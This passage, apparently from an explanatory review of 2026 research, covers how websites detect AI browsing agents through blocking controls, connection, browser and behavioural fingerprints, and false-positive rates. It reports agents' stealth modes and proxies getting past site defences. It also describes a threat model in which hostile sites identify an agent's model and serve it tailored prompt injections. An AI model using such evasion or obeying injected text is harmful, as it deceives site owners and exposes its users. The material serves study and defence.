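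### Cloudflare's free controls

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free protection, with similar results. They switched on Block AI Bots and AI Crawl Control, which lets a site owner block AI crawlers and assistants by name. They sent seven agents to the honeysite to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Only Manus, a cloud agent from Meta, could not complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because it had identified itself, since Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The other six agents were ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern.

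A site owner reading Cloudflare's logs could have thought it was stopping more agents than it was. During the Claude and Comet visits, Cloudflare blocked requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but those requests came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers. The agents kept working in browsers on the researchers' machines. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT Agent still finished its tasks.

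Wang and colleagues compare this result with their own classifier, which recognised all seven agents. The comparison is unfair to Cloudflare, because they trained the classifier on the same agents, while the free controls mainly block bots that Cloudflare already knows by name or address. Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid Bot Management or the rival products from HUMAN Security and DataDome, which draw on more kinds of evidence, so the result applies to small sites that rely on free tools. A bank or airline that pays for bot detection may do better, but neither study measured how much.

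The two studies had four agents in common: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern. In their normal modes, all four got past the free Cloudflare controls in both studies, even though the two teams used different sites and tasks and switched on slightly different controls.

### How many sites block automated browsers?

Even an agent that can get past a defence may seldom need to if few sites block automated browsers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) of the University of Bamberg measured how common such blocking is. They opened the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites in four browser set-ups, making 40,000 visits in late February and early March. The set-ups were Chromium and Firefox, each with a visible window and in "headless" mode, without one. Playwright controlled the browsers, and no language model was involved.

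When visited with headless Chromium, 15.2% of the sites returned an error that usually signals a refusal. For the other three set-ups, the figure was between 6.8% and 7.2%. These are percentages of all the sites, including more than 2,000 that the researchers could not reach for reasons such as a dead address. Among the sites that responded, about a fifth returned this kind of error to headless Chromium and just under a tenth did so to each of the others.

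Across all four set-ups, 1,554 sites refused access with such an error at least once, and the researchers attribute 82% of these to bot detection. In most of those cases, the error page showed signs of a known security product. In the rest, the site refused some set-ups and accepted others, which a general fault or a block on the whole network would not explain.

Much of this blocking still depends on how the visitor identifies itself. Headless Chromium's requests identify it as headless. In a follow-up experiment, that label accounted for three quarters of the blocks that affected only this set-up, and the remaining quarter involved some deeper form of detection.

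Whether a site blocked agents depended much more on which company delivered its pages than on how popular it was. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one set-up, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's and 5.1% on Google's. Cloudflare switches on some bot detection by default, even for non-paying customers.

The 37.0% seems to conflict with the honeysite results, where Cloudflare's free controls let through even the simplest download tools. The visitors' addresses may explain much of the difference. Fayolle and colleagues found that Bot Fight Mode blocked only traffic from known data centres, and their tests came from a university, while the Bamberg visits came from a data centre in Nuremberg. An agent working in a customer's browser at home would look more like the university's visitors, so websites would probably block it less often than they blocked the Bamberg browsers.

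Gundelach and colleagues visited only homepages, and sites often defend their login and payment pages more heavily. They also counted only explicit refusals, so they would have counted a site that quietly showed automated visitors different content as one that let them in.

Far more sites check for automation than block it. Of the 7,944 sites that loaded well enough to examine, 46% checked for at least one browser property whose only use is to reveal automation. Some may only record the result or feed it into a broader score. If these sites acted on the results, blocking could rise sharply without any new technology. However, an agent that runs as an extension in someone's ordinary browser may not show the same signs as one controlled through Playwright.

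### Newer agents and newer controls

Newer agents and models have appeared since these tests. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during their four months of observation. Many of the failures at Prosopo came from missed clicks, which developers can fix, so current agents may do better there. Refusals could become more or less common, because they depend on what each developer wants its agent to do.

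Cloudflare has also changed its controls. In July 2026 it gave every customer separate settings for search, training and agent traffic, as Lee and Becker announced. The agent setting can apply only to visitors that Cloudflare recognises as agents. In August Cloudflare introduced a feature that keeps a site's robots.txt in line with those settings (*Say it once*, 2026). In November it announced more tools for seeing personal agents and managing their access (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Neither access study covers these changes.

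## What gives an agent away in its connection, its browser and its behaviour?

OpenClaw got past every defence on Fayolle and colleagues' honeysites, but its visits still left traces. A site can record technical details of a visit without blocking anybody, and several research teams have trained classifiers to recognise agents from those details.

The details arrive in a fixed order. When the traveller's agent opens the airline's site to book the flight to Oslo, the airline sees a network address, then the opening message of an encrypted connection, then the browser's description of itself, and finally the agent's typing, scrolling and clicking.

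### The network address

Public databases list the company or network behind each IP address, so a site can often tell when a visit comes from a data centre. This doesn't help it detect an agent running on its user's own computer over a home connection. If a traveller looks up fares by hand in the morning and sends an agent to do it in the afternoon, the airline sees the same address both times.

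Some cloud agents also appear to come from people's homes. Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use each reached the honeysites from more than 30 networks. A reputation service classed only 1% of Skyvern's addresses and 2% of Browser Use's as data-centre addresses. Both advertise residential proxies, which relay requests through home internet connections. ChatGPT Agent always came from Cloudflare's network, and the service classed 88% of its addresses as data-centre addresses.

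Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on four-fifths of 1,370 visits by agents, scripted browsers and people, and tested it on the rest. Given only the network address and its provider, the classifier correctly identified the kind of visitor 59.6% of the time. It did better on cloud agents than on local ones, which had used the same networks as the human visitors. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary use, because the classifier could memorise addresses from its training data, and most visits to a busy site come from new addresses.

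### The opening message of the connection

Before the airline's server sends a page, it has to agree with the browser on how to encrypt it. The browser begins with a message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features ("extensions") it supports. This message is unencrypted, so the server can read the list and use it as the TLS fingerprint before it has any other information about the browser.

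JA4, a widely used format, condenses the message into a short code. A code beginning t13d1516h2 describes a connection that uses TLS 1.3 and offers 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers use to request pages. Chrome's codes often begin this way. ChatGPT Agent's code began t13d2812h2, which means it offered 28 encryption methods but only 12 extensions. No other visitor had the same code, so the classifier recognised ChatGPT Agent every time from the code alone.

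Local agents share this layer with their users too. Chrome's encryption software produces the same Client Hello whether a person or an extension is about to click. The researchers' own visits in Chrome shared several fingerprints with visits by OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome. One browser can also produce more than one fingerprint, for example when it resumes an earlier connection, so a new fingerprint doesn't always mean new software.

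The classifier's accuracy was 0.454 with the TLS fingerprint alone and 0.806 with the network address added, because visitors that match on one can differ on the other. For example, Browser Use's ordinary and stealth cloud modes had the same TLS fingerprints but used different kinds of address. Using both signals, the classifier recognised every cloud agent but still mixed up the local ones.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded more details of each connection, and their classifier reached an accuracy of 0.767. They ran six agents 30 times each on a test site and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The crawlers made the task easier because their connections look nothing like a browser's, and without them the average F1 score fell from 0.74 to about 0.64. The classifier recognised people well, but all 30 used the researchers' laptop,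 so it may only have learned to recognise that laptop.

It never recognised the agent based on Google's Gemini, whose connections looked almost the same as those of the Claude and ChatGPT agents. Kang and colleagues suggest the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran all three in the same kind of browser, since developers who use these companies' computer-control models usually supply the browser themselves. The honeysite study also supports this explanation, because it found that OpenAI's own cloud browser had a very distinctive fingerprint.

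The connection can even reflect the hardware. Kang and colleagues' agents fell into two groups according to which encryption method they listed first. Chromium orders the methods according to whether the computer has built-in support for one of them, so the same agent could change groups on another machine.

### The browser's description of itself

A request's headers include the user agent line and the visitor's preferred languages. Some agents don't disguise these. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents all identified their browser as headless Chrome, and none stated a preferred language. The headers alone gave an accuracy of 0.820, but they could not distinguish those three agents from one another.

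Once the page has loaded, its JavaScript can also read details such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Cloud agents often stand out because their operators run many copies of the same unusual machine. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang et al. also found that it listed Calibri as its only font. Manus reported no fonts.

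Fayolle and colleagues calculated how strongly a single value points to a particular tool:

V = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

The score is 1 if the tool always shows the value and no other tool does, as with ChatGPT Agent's screen size. Claude for Chrome's most common TLS fingerprint appeared in 60% of its connections and about 12% of other connections, so it scores 0.60 × 0.88, or about 0.53.

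Using the browser fingerprint alone, Fayolle and colleagues' classifier reached an accuracy of 0.931, and the only agents it confused were the two cloud modes of Browser Use. Adding the address and the TLS fingerprint raised accuracy to 0.993, or about two mistakes in each test of 274 visits.

Wang and colleagues found browser features less informative. They recorded 1,000 visits from each of their seven agents, spread over the three tasks, and 546 visits from 56 students. With the students' visits included, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.82 from browser features.

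The classifier's mistakes involved three local agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome. All three produced the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. The researchers ran Atlas only on that Mac but split the other two agents' visits among several computers, so Atlas accounted for most of the visits with that fingerprint. The classifier therefore labelled every visit with that fingerprint as Atlas.

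The 0.93 and the 0.82 don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests. Fayolle and colleagues included scripted browsers and several distinctive cloud services, which are easy to recognise. They ran their local agents on two Linux laptops and collected details that can differ between agents on the same computer, such as permission settings and signs of automation. In Wang and colleagues' test, three agents on one machine had identical fingerprints, so no classifier could tell them apart by fingerprint.

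The hardest case for the airline is a customer and an agent taking turns in the customer's own browser. No student in Wang and colleagues' study shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers' computers. Wang and colleagues warn that fingerprints could still overlap in practice.

Fayolle and colleagues came closer to this case, because people and local agents used the same laptops, but the only human visits were 40 by the researchers themselves. They also recorded the battery's state and the browser's use of storage, which depend on when a visit takes place, so the classifier may have separated some visits by test conditions rather than by whether a person or an agent was in control.

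### Disguises that contradict themselves

Software can report false details about itself, but a browser gives these details in several places, and they should match. Crawl4AI, for example, sent a user agent string naming an older version of its browser, while JavaScript on the page could still read the true version.

Some agents give contradictory details about the computer they are running on. On Wang and colleagues' Mac, Skyvern reported the right operating system but a different screen size and time zone from the other agents on the same machine (New York instead of Los Angeles). ChatGPT Agent sometimes claimed to be on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of Command+V.

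Other signs appear in the headers. In Kang and colleagues' study, 93% of requests from the agent framework AutoGen had contradictory headers, typically naming Microsoft Edge in one and headless Chrome in another. Browsers also label each request with what it is for and where it came from. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, Kang and colleagues found combinations of these labels that they considered impossible for a real browser. One such combination is a request for an image inside a page, labelled as though it had not come from any page.

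Such contradictions may explain some of the stealth modes' failures on the honeysites. But a contradiction shows only that something has changed the browser's report. A person using a privacy tool to hide their screen size or time zone could also produce one, and neither team tested browsers with such tools.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking

Wang and colleagues' classifier told visitors apart far better by their behaviour than by their browser features. It used 50 measurements of behaviour, such as how long each key stayed down and how far the page moved in each scroll. It achieved an F1 score of 0.9994 from behaviour alone, equivalent to about one mistake in 1,500 test visits, and 1.0 from behaviour and browser features together.

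Typing differed the most visibly. The table gives the averages in milliseconds:

| Visitor | How it entered text | Gap between keys | Time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Typed | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Skyvern | Typed at most the last 20 characters | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude for Chrome, told to type | Typed | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut | None | 66.6 |
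| Comet | Pasted, using a shortcut first on Windows | None | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Pasted | None | None |

People also typed less regularly. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of about 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. People often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field all at once, without any keystrokes. In the forum task, every agent had instructions to type its reply rather than paste it, but only Claude changed its method. An agent's instructions, as well as its software, can therefore affect how it enters text.

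Wang and colleagues checked two of the typing patterns against the agents' published code. Skyvern's code contains the 20-character rule and a gap of 10 milliseconds, close to what they measured. Browser Use's code specifies 18 milliseconds between keys, but the site recorded about 5. The researchers think the browser queued keystrokes while it was busy and then processed them in a burst. If so, the pattern comes partly from the browser and could vary with the computer's speed.

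Deletions were less useful for telling agents from people, because people deleted text about as often as Skyvern and Manus did, presumably to correct mistakes. Skyvern sometimes typed an answer, deleted all of it and typed another with the same meaning, while Manus pressed delete before it filled in a field.

The agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to a particular part of the page, and landed in the same places on repeated visits. Wang and colleagues infer that these agents use the page's code to find what they need. Claude, Comet, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in a series of bursts, which suggests that they inspect one screenful at a time. Browser Use scrolled in both ways. People generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled even further and longer than people did.

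For all seven agents, the site recorded a single movement of the mouse pointer, at the place where the agent was about to click, and then the click. People's pointers left a continuous path with curves and changes of direction. The range of angles in that path was the classifier's second most useful behavioural measurement, after whether the visitor had pasted anything.

These are differences between groups in an experiment, and neither sign proves that a visitor is an agent. People also paste text, and phone users have no mouse pointer.

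Kang and colleagues also achieved perfect accuracy from behaviour, though their test site probably made this easier. The classifier's input included which pages a visitor had used, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs. Another page had a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and of the agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. An ordinary shop may not have features that separate the agents this clearly.

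The two studies seem to disagree about mouse movement, but they may have observed the same behaviour. Kang and colleagues report real pointer movement by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT based on the total distance between recorded positions. That distance would also increase if the pointer jumped from one click to the next.

The teams recorded different typing. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Skyvern produced almost no keystrokes, and the Claude agent typed every character without a special instruction. The teams used different software versions, and probably different harnesses for Claude, so the product's name alone doesn't determine how an agent types.

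Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to perform at its best, and most of the agents' tasks were over by then. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute. Kang and colleagues found headers and TLS details more useful during the first few requests and behaviour more useful later. With all their evidence combined, the F1 score passed 0.60 after three requests. That might be enough for the airline to watch a visitor more closely, but not to turn a customer away.

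### Recognising the model

These results identify products but may not reveal the models inside them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model leaves its own pattern.

The researchers ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js, which shows them pages only as screenshots. Each model received the same 1,050 tasks, either answering questions with Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script added to the pages recorded what the site's owner could have recorded, and the researchers computed 41 measurements from each visit. These included the time before the first action, the variation in the pauses, the spread of clicks across the screen and the share of clicks that landed on links.

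The study's main result, an F1 score of up to 0.96, is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. The average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79 on each set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. The least recognisable model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 0.45 on one of the shopping sets.

Timing was the strongest evidence, so the classifier could have been recognising the servers rather than the models. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on visits made with one program still scored about 0.83 or 0.84 on visits made with the other. Without timing information it scored between 0.70 and 0.73, so the models also differed in their actions. The researchers didn't vary the hardware or the servers' location, which could affect timing on the open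 web.

A model's ability had little to do with how easy it was to identify. UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered fewer than 3% of the questions in one set correctly but was among the easiest models to identify, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was harder to identify than most.

The study included no human visits, so its classifier, like the one for shibboleth traps, would attribute even the traveller's own clicks to a model. The airline would first have to detect the agent by other means. It would also need training data from the agent's harness, because a classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another.

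The airline would also need a fairly long visit. A site records an event for each action, such as a click, scroll, key press or page load. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that reads one page and leaves may not do enough for the classifier to recognise its model.

### How fingerprints can be used against agents and their users

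Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a danger to people who use agents. Models differ in which prompt injections work on them, so a hostile site that recognised an agent's model could choose an effective injection and show it only to agents running that model. A security researcher who checked the page with a different model would not see the injection.

A site could also give one model false information, or send it through confusing pages that make it use far more computation at the user's expense. Lugoloobi and colleagues showed experimentally that a site can often identify the model, but they didn't carry out any of these attacks. They rely on other research for what an attacker could do next.

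An attacker can tolerate more mistakes than a shop can. A shop that mistakes a customer for an agent may lose a sale, but an attacker who misidentifies a model only ends up using a less effective injection. If the visitor is a person, the hidden text has no effect. A classifier that is right three times out of four may therefore be accurate enough for an attacker, even if it is too unreliable for a shop to use for blocking visitors.

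The method also takes little time and money. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected all their recordings in about three days and paid $2,890 for the models they used through an API. Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds. The agent has no direct sign that the site is identifying it, since the script only records ordinary actions. The researchers tried two defences for agents, and each worked only until they retrained the classifier on the altered behaviour.

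Fingerprinting an agent can expose its user too, because a local agent usually reports the settings of its user's computer. Claude for Chrome can also use the cookies already in the user's browser, which could let a site link the agent's visit to the user's earlier ones.

A site that looks for agents by their behaviour has to record how all its visitors type and move the mouse, including people who never use an agent. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people whose browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a session. The airline could use the same recordings to recognise a customer who has not logged in.

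## How often would such detection be wrong in live traffic?

The number of wrong alarms depends on the traffic as well as the detector. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 9,900 of the 10,000 agents and 9,900 of the 990,000 people, so half of its alarms are wrong.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

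| Visits from agents | False positive rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all visits that really come from agents), r the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

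When agents are rare, reducing a detector's false positive rate improves its precision far more than catching more agents does. If agents make 1% of visits and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human visits, only 50.3% of its alarms will be right, even if it catches every agent. If agents make 0.1% of visits and the owner wants nine out of ten alarms to be right, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one human visit in 9,000.

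### How common are agents?

Statistics about bots in general don't give the base rate for agents, because most bots are not agents. The share of visits that come from agents can also change quickly. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that agent traffic grew roughly eightyfold in a year. Suppose that a site's agent traffic grew that much while its human traffic stayed the same, and that agents now make 1% of its visits. A detector with error rates of 1% would have been right in about one alarm out of 80 a year ago, and the same detector would be right in one out of two now.

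The growth is also unsteady. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) records a 14.8% rise in June 2026, followed by a decline in July. Forecasts have been poor even for bots as a whole. Cloudflare's chief executive predicted in March that bots would not pass half of traffic until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026), but they passed that mark in June.

Base rates also differ between sites. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data involved retail, streaming and media, or travel, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. So the airline in the Oslo example probably sees a larger share of agents than a town council does, and the same detector would be right more often when it flags a visitor to the airline's site.

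A site owner can't find the base rate just by counting alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, a site that no agent visited would still get alarms on 1% of its visits. To work out how many alarms are real, the owner must know the false positive rate accurately.

### Could the studies have measured the error rate?

The fingerprinting studies got their near-perfect scores on data in which agents and other automated visitors far outnumbered people. People made 546 of the roughly 7,500 visits that Wang and colleagues recorded, and 40 of the 1,370 that Fayolle and colleagues used for their classifier. When agents make 93% of visits, as in Wang and colleagues' data, a detector can wrongly flag 5% of people and still have more than 99% of its flagged visits come from agents. If agents made 1% of visits, about 17% of the visits it flagged would come from agents.

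The human samples were also too small to measure a low error rate. Fayolle and colleagues tested their classifier on a fifth of the visits at a time, so each test included about eight human visits, all made by the researchers. Misclassifying one of them would have meant a false positive rate of about 12.5%. They repeated the test on ten random splits of the data, but these reused the same 40 human visits.

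Wang and colleagues' test set would have contained about 109 human visits, and the classifier made no mistakes when it used browser and behavioural features together. If its true false positive rate is f, the probability of no false positives in n independent human visits is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about one in 20 for n = 109 and f = 2.7%. The test therefore can't rule out a false positive rate of 2.7% at the usual 5% significance level. At that rate, the invented site with a million visits would wrongly flag more than 26,000 human visits.

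The same reasoning shows how large a sample a site would need. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below f, after a test without a single false alarm:

n ≈ 3 ÷ f

To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human visits, the researchers would need about 3,000 such visits with no wrong flags. They would need about 4,700 if the detector wrongly flagged one visit, and about 6,300 if it wrongly flagged two. To estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within half its value either way, they would need about 15,000 visits, of which the detector would wrongly flag about 15.

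The visits would also have to be independent. Wang and colleagues' 56 students averaged almost ten visits each, and a person probably types much the same way each time. If the researchers split the data by visit, as their description suggests, the classifier had usually trained on other visits by the same student on the same computer. A harder test would use only students whose visits were all kept out of the training data. Undergraduates are also a narrow group, as the researchers acknowledge. A test on 3,000 students from one university could establish a low error rate for those students and still miss problems among older customers.

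An earlier study, *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), had more data from real people and found a higher error rate. Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues bought about half a million requests from 20 services that sell bot traffic and wrote rules to detect contradictory browser fingerprints, such as an iPhone without a touchscreen. They then applied the rules to the 2,206 requests that arrived through a private link they had given to students.

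The rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of the requests, or about 70. Venugopalan and colleagues call this a low rate and suspect that some students were experimenting with software that changes the user agent line. But if agents made 1% of the visits to a site, about three quarters of the alarms from a detector with this error rate would be false, even if it caught every agent. The rules were written for conventional bots, so they might catch far fewer agents.

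### Unfamiliar tasks, sites and agents

A live site also receives visits unlike those in the training data. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. These are the F1 scores:

| Task left out of training | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and browser features |
|---|---|---|
| Posting in a forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
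| Booking a flight | 0.63 | 0.97 |

When the training data included all three tasks, both scores were at or near 1. Adding browser features helped so much because they stay the same across tasks, while behaviour changes with the task, since a forum post involves more typing than a purchase.

But the agents ran on the same few systems for every task, and the students presumably used the same computers too, so the classifier could have recognised computers it had already seen. A new visitor's computer would not be in the training data, so the scores of 0.93 to 0.97 are better evidence that the method works on new pages than on new visitors. Mistaking one agent for another also counts as an error in these scores, so they don't show how many people the classifier wrongly flagged.

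Lugoloobi and colleagues, who tried to identify the model inside an agent, found even larger drops. Their classifier's score averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.30 when they trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Amazon, and to 0.26 when they trained it on Amazon and tested it on Wikipedia.

The classifier performed poorly even when it trained on one of two sets of questions on Wikipedia and was tested on the other, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.50. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the F1 score was 0.97 when the classifier had trained on the same question set and 0.02 when it had trained only on the other.

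Scores fell most when the harness changed. In a test with six models, where guessing would score about 0.17, a classifier trained on one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on another. Training on visits from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Training on a mix of tasks from one site worked about as well. A detector can therefore handle different harnesses and tasks if its owner has collected examples of them beforehand.

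The classifier also scored lower when it had more models to choose from. It scored about 0.97 with two candidates, but with 14 it scored 0.78 on one set of tasks and 0.74 on another. A busy site may receive visits from many more than 14 models, running in many harnesses.

Some of those models will be new to the classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn, then tested whether the classifier could flag its visits as unfamiliar. They measured the probability that a random visit by the unknown model is rated less familiar than a random visit by a known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks.

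Seed-2.0-Lite, the model with the highest score when the classifier had trained on it, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets when it was left out of training. Its visits looked more familiar to the classifier than those of models it had trained on. A site seeing this model for the first time would probably mistake it for another model without any warning.

Wang and colleagues' classifier has no "unknown" category, so it would label a new agent as one of the seven in its training data or as a person. They think some differences between agents and people may extend to other agents. That is plausible for the missing pointer movements, a trait all seven agents shared, but they didn't test it by leaving an agent out of the training data.

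Fayolle and colleagues tested their classifier on traffic from uninvited visitors to their honeysites, collected between January and May 2026, excluding the weeks of their own experiments. They found no clear match with any agent they had studied. Most of the visitors were crawlers and security scanners that did not run JavaScript. Few people would find the sites' random address, so this test can't measure how often the classifier would flag ordinary customers.

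### How quickly do detectors go out of date?

ChatGPT Agent produced seven different browser fingerprints during Wang and colleagues' experiments, probably because OpenAI was changing the software behind it. The fingerprints of people's browsers change too. Fayolle and colleagues found that Firefox's TLS fingerprint differed between versions 136 and 147 because the newer version supported one more TLS extension. A detector that treats unfamiliar fingerprints as suspicious could therefore flag people who have just updated their browsers.

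The mix of agents also shifts. According to HUMAN Security (2026), Perplexity's Comet accounted for 47.6% of agent traffic in June, and Claude (20.8%) had overtaken ChatGPT Atlas (16.5%). ChatGPT Agent accounted for 7.0%. Wang and colleagues studied products from all four groups, so their choice of agents appears sound, but HUMAN can only count the agents it recognises. A single update to Comet could affect nearly half of the agent traffic a detector is supposed to catch.

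Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their classifier against deliberate changes in agents' behavior. Random delays between an agent's actions greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Retraining it on delayed visits recovered most of the loss, because it then relied more on what the agents did and where they clicked. In a separate test with four models, new browsing instructions reduced the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

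The site always responded last in these tests, so the results may overstate its advantage. Retraining is quick once the data are ready, but the owner first has to notice that the agents have changed and collect visits whose source is certain. Collecting such visits is fairly easy for a commercial product, which the owner can send to the site on purpose, but much harder for a private harness that only an attacker has.

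Venugopalan and colleagues argue that bots will struggle to keep up, because a browser fingerprint contains many related values and a convincing fake has to get all of them right. The stealth modes that made some agents easier to detect support this argument. In the researchers' own test, rules based on 80% of the bot requests worked almost as well on the other 20%, but both groups of requests came from the same services over the same period, so the bots had no chance to adapt. None of these studies followed a detector and its targets through several rounds of changes, and it remains unclear which side adapts faster.

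Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents become more humanlike and today's signs of automation become less reliable. A detector can now look for a pointer that jumps straight to each button, which is unusual for a person using a mouse. If agents begin to move the pointer along a path, the detector will have to rely on finer differences, and it will miss more agents or wrongly flag more people whose movements are unusual.

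### Who gets wrongly flagged?

A false positive rate can be very high for particular groups even when the average is low. Venugopalan and colleagues tested this with 300 requests from privacy-protecting browsers and extensions. Their rules flagged every request from Tor Browser, which sends its traffic through relays in other places, so the visitor's network address suggested one location and the browser's time zone another.

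Two existing detectors, DataDome and BotD, received the same traffic. DataDome also flagged every Tor request, along with 41% of requests from Brave, a browser that alters some of its fingerprint to prevent tracking. It accepted roughly the first ten Brave requests from each device and then flagged the rest. BotD flagged no requests from either browser. Yet the two detectors had caught similar shares of the purchased bot traffic, 55% for DataDome and 47% for BotD. The share of bots a detector catches is therefore a poor predictor of how often it flags people who use privacy tools.

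The researchers' rules flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with the ad blockers uBlock Origin and Adblock Plus. These privacy tools block tracking requests without changing what the browser reports about itself.

Venugopalan and colleagues expect few people to be affected, because Brave has about 1% of the browser market and Tor probably has less. But agents may be just as rare. If Brave users made 1% of visits and a detector flagged 41% of those visits, Brave users alone would account for 4,100 false alarms per million visits. On a site where agents make 0.1% of visits, or 1,000 per million, that is about four times the number of agent visits.

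A second detector could remove most false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In the example at the start, half of the flagged visitors are people. If such a second detector had the same error rates as the first, 99% of the visitors flagged by both would be agents. But detectors often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. For example, a Tor user would have failed both DataDome's check and the researchers' rules every time.

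The same person may also have trouble on many sites, because sites that rely on one company's detector share its mistakes. Gundelach and colleagues found that a majority of websites use content delivery networks that offer bot detection, though not all of these sites switch it on.

Other people come under suspicion because of their internet provider. Providers that are short of IP addresses often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, usually without their knowledge. In *One IP address, many users*, written for Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise these shared addresses and compared how websites treated them.

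Cloudflare's bot detection labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from shared addresses as bots, compared with 4.7% for other addresses. The average was 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for others, so traffic from shared addresses appeared more human overall. Even so, shared addresses were three times as likely to hit request limits set by Cloudflare's customers, since a limit that is generous for one person can be far too low when many people share an address.

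This affects some regions much more than others. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, and African providers tend to put more customers behind each one. Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's bot detection is resilient to the problem. The similar medians support that view, but they don't show how many people the system mislabelled, because nobody knew which requests came from bots.

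There is hardly any evidence on how often detection is wrong about people who use assistive technology. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fayolle and colleagues report error rates for visitors who use screen readers, voice control or similar tools. There is good reason to worry that these visitors would be mistaken for agents, because typing rhythm and mouse movement were among the strongest signs that separated people from agents in Wang and colleagues' study. Someone who dictates may fill in a field without pressing a key, and someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no pointer path.

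If one visitor in 200 browses this way and a detector flags all of them, they alone would raise its false positive rate to 0.5%, five times the 0.1% in the more favourable examples. A study of 56 students could easily include no such visitors and report no errors.

Venugopalan and colleagues recommend showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so they don't have to solve one on every visit. Most people would then face a short delay instead of losing a purchase. This doesn't help a blind customer who can't solve the puzzle, and Tor Browser deletes its cookies when it closes, so its users would have to solve another CAPTCHA each time they reopened it.

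## How does an agent prove its identity with a signature?

Detectors that rely on typing patterns or browser settings sometimes misclassify people as agents. Cryptographic signatures largely avoid this error because nobody produces a valid one by accident. If an agent booking a flight signs its requests, the airline can recognise it without studying how its customers type. But this works only for agents whose operators choose to sign.

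### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

Agents and crawlers that identify themselves usually put a name in the user agent line, publish a list of their network addresses, or do both. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft standard for Web Bot Auth, explains the weaknesses of each method.

Any program can put another program's name in its user agent line, and an honest agent may have a reason to leave its own name out. Some sites use the line to choose which version of a page to send, so an agent running Chromium may send Chromium's usual text to get a page that displays properly.

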